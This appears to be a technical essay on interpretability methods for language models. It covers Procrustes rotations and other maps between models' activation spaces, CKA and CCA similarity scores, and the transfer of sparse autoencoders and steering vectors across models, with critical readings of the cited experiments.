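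This doesn't contradict Hewitt, because any function has an exact linear equivalent at a single nonzero input. If a function sends x to y, the matrix yxᵀ / (x · x) also does. For example, the matrix with two rows of (1.5, 0.5) sends (3, 1) to (5, 5), whatever function produced that output. So the tiny error confirms that Golden's calculation is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves linearly.

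Golden's matrices are more useful than this generic one because they follow the model's computation. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The main write directions of the matrices for this prompt decode to possible next words such as "most" and "first", and the read directions decode to words from the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin". We can also split the calculation by layer to see where the prediction forms. But the frozen factors determine where the model attends and which neurons activate, and the matrices don't show how the model computed those factors.

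Golden's matrices are exact for one text, but we have to recompute them for each new text. The J-lens uses the same matrix for every text, so we can compare its readings across texts, but it may be wrong about any one of them.

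## Matching the vector spaces of two models

The linear maps so far act within one model. Researchers also want to know whether two models have learned the same things, and whether a probe, a steering vector or a dictionary of features from one model works in another.

If two models have the same architecture but are trained from different random initial weights, coordinate 7 of one model's residual stream doesn't correspond to coordinate 7 of the other's. Rotating a whole model leaves its function unchanged, so the training text doesn't tie any feature to a particular axis. Adam's updates do depend on the stored axes, but they follow the same rule for every axis, so one training run may develop an outlier in coordinate 7 and another in coordinate 203.

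To translate between the two spaces, we run both models on the same texts and record pairs of activations at comparable layers. If the models split text into tokens differently, we can use only positions where both have processed the same text, such as the ends of words. We also subtract each model's average activation, because a rotation about the origin can't correct a difference between the averages.

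### The orthogonal Procrustes fit

Put the first model's centred activations in a matrix X, with one input per row, and the second model's in Y, with the inputs in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix R that makes XR as close as possible to Y. (Because the activations are rows here, R multiplies from the right. A column activation x becomes Rᵀx.)

The squared distance between XR and Y is

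‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. R preserves lengths, so only the last term depends on it, and the best R makes that trace as large as possible. Take the SVD XᵀY = USVᵀ. A trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

tr(RᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(S VᵀRᵀU).

VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches that sum when VᵀRᵀU is the identity, which gives

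R = UVᵀ.

For example, let the first model's activations be (2, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives, and the second model's (0, 2), (−1, 0) and their negatives. Then

```
XᵀY = |  0  8 |        R = UVᵀ = |  0  1 |
      | -2  0 |                  | -1  0 |
```

R sends (2, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which matches the second model. If the second model had (0, 6) in place of (0, 2), the formula would give the same R, because it discards the singular values. The fit would then have an error, because R would not include the threefold stretch.

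*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal dimensions among the method's requirements, but a rectangular R can map between models of different widths. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) used one to map Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters into the 5,120-dimensional space of the 12-billion-parameter model. A map from a wide model to a narrow one has to discard some dimensions.

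### Permutations, linear maps and similarity scores

Procrustes is one of several ways to compare two spaces, and they differ in which changes of basis they ignore.

| Method | Ignores | Can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation matching | reordering of coordinates | a match that needs a rotation |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | rotations and reflections | whether individual axes match |
| Unrestricted linear map | any invertible change | differences in lengths and angles |
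| CCA | any invertible change | how little of the activations the shared directions explain |
| CKA | rotations and overall scaling | disagreement in low-variance directions |

Permutation matching pairs each neuron of one model with a neuron of the other to maximise the total correlation between pairs. It suits MLP neurons, whose nonlinearity rules out rotations. In the residual stream, it could fail to match a model with a rotated copy of itself.

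Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a direction in each space such that the two readings correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for readings uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the dot products between inputs in one model with those in the other. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

These scores can differ widely. Suppose two models with 100 dimensions share one direction of variance 100, and their other 99 directions have variance 1 and are unrelated. With unlimited data, CKA is 0.99 because it squares the covariances, which makes the large direction dominate. The average CCA correlation is 0.01 because it counts all directions equally. A Procrustes score, the sum of the singular values of XᵀY divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖, is 0.50. When there are no more inputs than dimensions, CCA and an unrestricted linear map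 can give a perfect score to unrelated models because they can fit any such set of inputs.

Large values distort CKA in practice too. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The average CKA between late-layer activations from different model families was 0.76, and it rose to 0.88 when they clipped extreme values. The average for J-lens vectors was 0.78, but it was still 0.57 when they randomised every layer and kept only the trained unembedding, so much of that score doesn't depend on what the layers learned.

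CKA and Procrustes are closely related. If two models give the same dot product for every pair of inputs, some rotation maps one set of activations exactly onto the other. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if the dot products nearly agree, a rotation aligns the two sets closely.

### One model's dictionary in another model

McCann tested whether a rotation is enough to make a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from one model work in another. The smaller experiment used two-layer transformers that track how deeply brackets are nested and whether they match. Each has 104,000 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. McCann trained one model, then four more with the first one's embedding and unembedding weights frozen, and separately trained five that shared no weights. The larger experiment used nine public Pythia-70m models with different random seeds and 512-dimensional residual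 streams.

The measure is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The table gives the results inside the networks.

| | Toy models, shared input and output weights | Toy models, nothing shared | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's SAE, no rotation | below 0 | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Another model's SAE, after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
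| Distance of R from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

In the toy models with shared input and output weights, one rotation brought the sparse autoencoder's explained variance on another model within 0.025 of what it reached on the model it was trained on. In the Pythia models, the recovery was less even, and it was smallest before the first layer.

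These numbers show that the fitted rotation works, but they are weaker evidence that the features match. McCann also gave the toy model's SAEs Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAEs reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that only lined up the directions of high and low variance could therefore account for most of the recovery.

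A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models was at most 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation above 0.5, so the rotation recovers only part of the dictionary.

McCann describes the models as computing the same function in different coordinates. That is roughly true of the toy models, which nearly all solve the same task almost perfectly, but less true of Pythia. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Pythia models with different seeds choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions. By the end of training, their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

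The weights matched much less well than the activations. McCann searched over the changes that preserve a toy model's function, but the worst-matching weight matrix still differed by a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, against a target of 0.001. The effects of removing components from one model correlated with the effects in another at only 0.52 to 0.69. So two models can have similar activations up to a rotation and still compute them differently.

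The basis also drifts during a single training run. McCann moved an SAE between the step 3,000 and step 143,000 checkpoints of one Pythia model, at one layer. Its explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. The fitted rotation was about half as far from the identity as the rotations fitted between different seeds.

### How random is the rotation?

The distance from the identity is a weaker test of randomness than it looks. For any orthogonal R,

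‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

A random rotation usually has a trace between about −2 and 2, so its Frobenius distance from the identity is close to √(2d). Any other orthogonal matrix with a trace near zero is about as far from the identity. For example, moving every coordinate one place along, with the last becoming the first, only reorders the axes, but the matrix that does this has a trace of exactly zero.

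McCann therefore ran two more tests. The first compared R's eigenvalues, which for an orthogonal matrix are points on the unit circle, with those of random rotations, and found no detectable difference (p ≈ 1.000). This also proves little, because a matrix that only shifts the coordinates cyclically by one place also has eigenvalues spread evenly around the circle. The p-value also assumes independent observations, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation tend to be spaced apart. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the work, McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim in particular.

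The second test is more convincing. The nearest reordering of the coordinates was 29.6 away from R, about as far as one would expect for a random matrix, so R isn't mostly a reordering.

The fitted rotation R could still be partly a permutation of the coordinates, with some signs flipped. Outlier coordinates are a reason to suspect this, because a random rotation would spread them out, as Elhage and colleagues saw. If both models have outliers that vary from token to token, a good fit should map outlier axes to outlier axes, and a few entries of R should be close to 1 or −1. In a random 512-dimensional rotation, a typical entry has magnitude of about 0.04.

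McCann's tests would probably miss such entries. Entries off the diagonal don't affect the trace. Each one would bring R only about 0.03 closer to the nearest reordering, and that distance already varied by about as much between pairs of models. Constant outliers would not show up at all, because centring removes them.

Theory also suggests that the rotation between two runs should be uniformly random under gradient descent with initial weights that favour no direction, because a model and any rotated copy of it are then equally likely results of training. With Adam, this argument covers only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Everything McCann reports is consistent with a rotation that is random except along a few special axes. The largest entries of R and the kurtosis of each model's activations would show whether this description is right.

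### Decoder directions that should not match

One result is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and compared their decoder columns without any rotation. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. In the toy models, the best matches averaged 0.89.

If the two models' spaces differ by a random rotation, their decoder columns shouldn't match closely. A feature along v in one model would lie along the rotated v in the other, which would be nearly perpendicular to v. With 4,096 decoder columns in 512 dimensions, the best match by chance has a cosine of about 0.16.

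McCann's explanation is that the decoder columns align while the encoder reads from a rotated basis. But an SAE's encoder and decoder work on the same activations, so rotating those activations rotates the directions of both. Both findings could hold only if the rotation mapped the set of decoder columns almost onto itself, which a random rotation wouldn't do.

Shared initialisation of the SAEs is a more likely explanation. The Pythia models had different initial weights, because van der Wal and colleagues changed these and the composition of the training batches with each seed. McCann doesn't report whether the SAEs started from the same random numbers. If they did, every feature that training barely moved would match its counterpart, whatever the two models had learned.

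*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) compares the initial and final decoder directions of features. It leaves out features that never activate because their cosines clustered at 1.

Even SAEs trained on the same model agree less when they start from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred across seeds. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activity, the type McCann used, were more stable than newer types, but 99% agreement between two different models would still be surprising.

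One could settle the question by retraining the SAEs from different random seeds, dropping the inactive features, and comparing the decoders before and after rotation. If the rotation account is right, the cosines should be low before rotation and high after it. Even then, some features may not match one to one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features that don't recur across seeds often belong to a small subspace that does recur, and that each SAE divides that subspace into features differently.

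### Moving steering vectors

McCann also added steering vectors from one model to others without rotating them. In the toy models with shared input and output weights, there were three outcomes:

- A vector that shifts the reported bracket depth worked as well in the other models as in its own. The shared unembedding fixes this direction.
- A vector that stops the model from marking a sequence as invalid needed about four times the strength.
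- A vector that amplifies the signal for closing brackets did nothing in its own model at low strength but lowered accuracy by 0.183 in the others.

McCann calls the third outcome "inverted". In Pythia, which has no shared weights, all three vectors tested (for sentiment, names and the size of numbers) had this outcome. They changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the predictions of the model they came from.

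The name is misleading because the Pythia experiment measured the size of the change as a KL divergence, which has no sign. The results don't show, for instance, that a sentiment vector made another model's text more negative. An unrelated vector of the same length might disturb the predictions just as much, so the experiment needed random vectors for comparison. McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model but reports no test of this, and the post lists it as a prediction.

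Murphy and Brostow ran a test of this kind on 17 models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one model's J-lens vectors to those of a second model from a different family, then applied it to the vectors of 300 other words. At the middle layers, the rotated vector made its word the second model's top choice among 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for an unrestricted linear map and 98.2% for the second model's own vector.

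Steering towards "dog" also has side effects, such as making "puppy" more likely. The rotated vector's side effects had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vector, compared with 0.85 for the linear map. Most of this gap came from differences in variance along each model's axes. Whitening each model's vectors before the rotation, then restoring the receiving model's variances, raised the correlation to 0.84.

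A rotation fitted on activations for single words also transferred vectors for seven personality traits between chat models. On average, the transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

Comparing a rotation only with the best linear map can make a weak match look strong. Murphy and Brostow moved word vectors from language models into image classifiers trained without text. Vectors moved by rotation had 84% of the effect of those moved by the linear map, but only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors.

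### When a rotation is not enough

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about rotations in *Thinking in Different Spaces*. They mapped activations from five larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to four smaller ones. On questions that test truthfulness, a linear map with a constant shift had an average R² (the share of variance it predicts) of 0.34, while a rotation had −0.56. On arithmetic problems, the figures were 0.26 and −1.29.

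Part of this difference comes from the measure. A rotation can't shrink its predictions when they correlate weakly with the target. If rotated activations have the same variance as the target and a correlation of ρ with it, their R² is 2ρ − 1, while a map that can also shrink them reaches ρ². At ρ = 0.4, the rotation scores −0.2 and the other map scores 0.16, although their directions are equally good. An R² of 0.34 with shrinking corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.583, for which the rotation would score 0.17, so shrinking doesn't explain the whole gap. The tested rotation also had no constant shift, and it had to map the activations of wide models into narrower spaces.

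Armstrong and colleagues say the rotation did worse than a baseline with shuffled pairs. But that baseline was a linear map that could shrink its predictions, which a rotation can't do, so the comparison doesn't show that the rotation was worse than chance.

One of their linear maps, fitted on the truthfulness questions, had an R² of −3.83 on arithmetic, so a good fit on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Replacing a small model's activations with translated ones corrected its answers to 14% to 50% of the questions that only the larger model had got right, depending on the pair. This share was almost unrelated to R², so a better fit did not mean more useful transfer.

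*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) also found a large error that seemed to matter little for retrieval. After a rotation mapped activations between models trained on different languages, the error in one layer was 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. Yet neither a more general linear map nor a small neural network improved retrieval across the two models. Of the remaining error, 93% lay outside the ten directions with the most variance. This makes the error harmless for retrieval, but a later layer could still use a low-variance direction.

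Under a general linear map, a dictionary's encoder rows and decoder columns transform differently, so moving it takes more care. Chen and colleagues fitted one map from a small model to a larger one and another back. They used the first to map the decoder columns into the larger model's space, and the second to map the larger model's activations into the small model's space before applying the small model's encoder. The resulting SAE was worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because its decoder columns could span only as many dimensions as the small model has. In Pythia, though, starting training from the transferred SAE saved 30–50% of the computation needed to reach a high explained variance. Steering vectors that change the language of a response transferred well from Gemma 2B to 9B for some languages and poorly for others.

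Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between their three models, using the appropriate map for each. The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance accuracy. The mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance.
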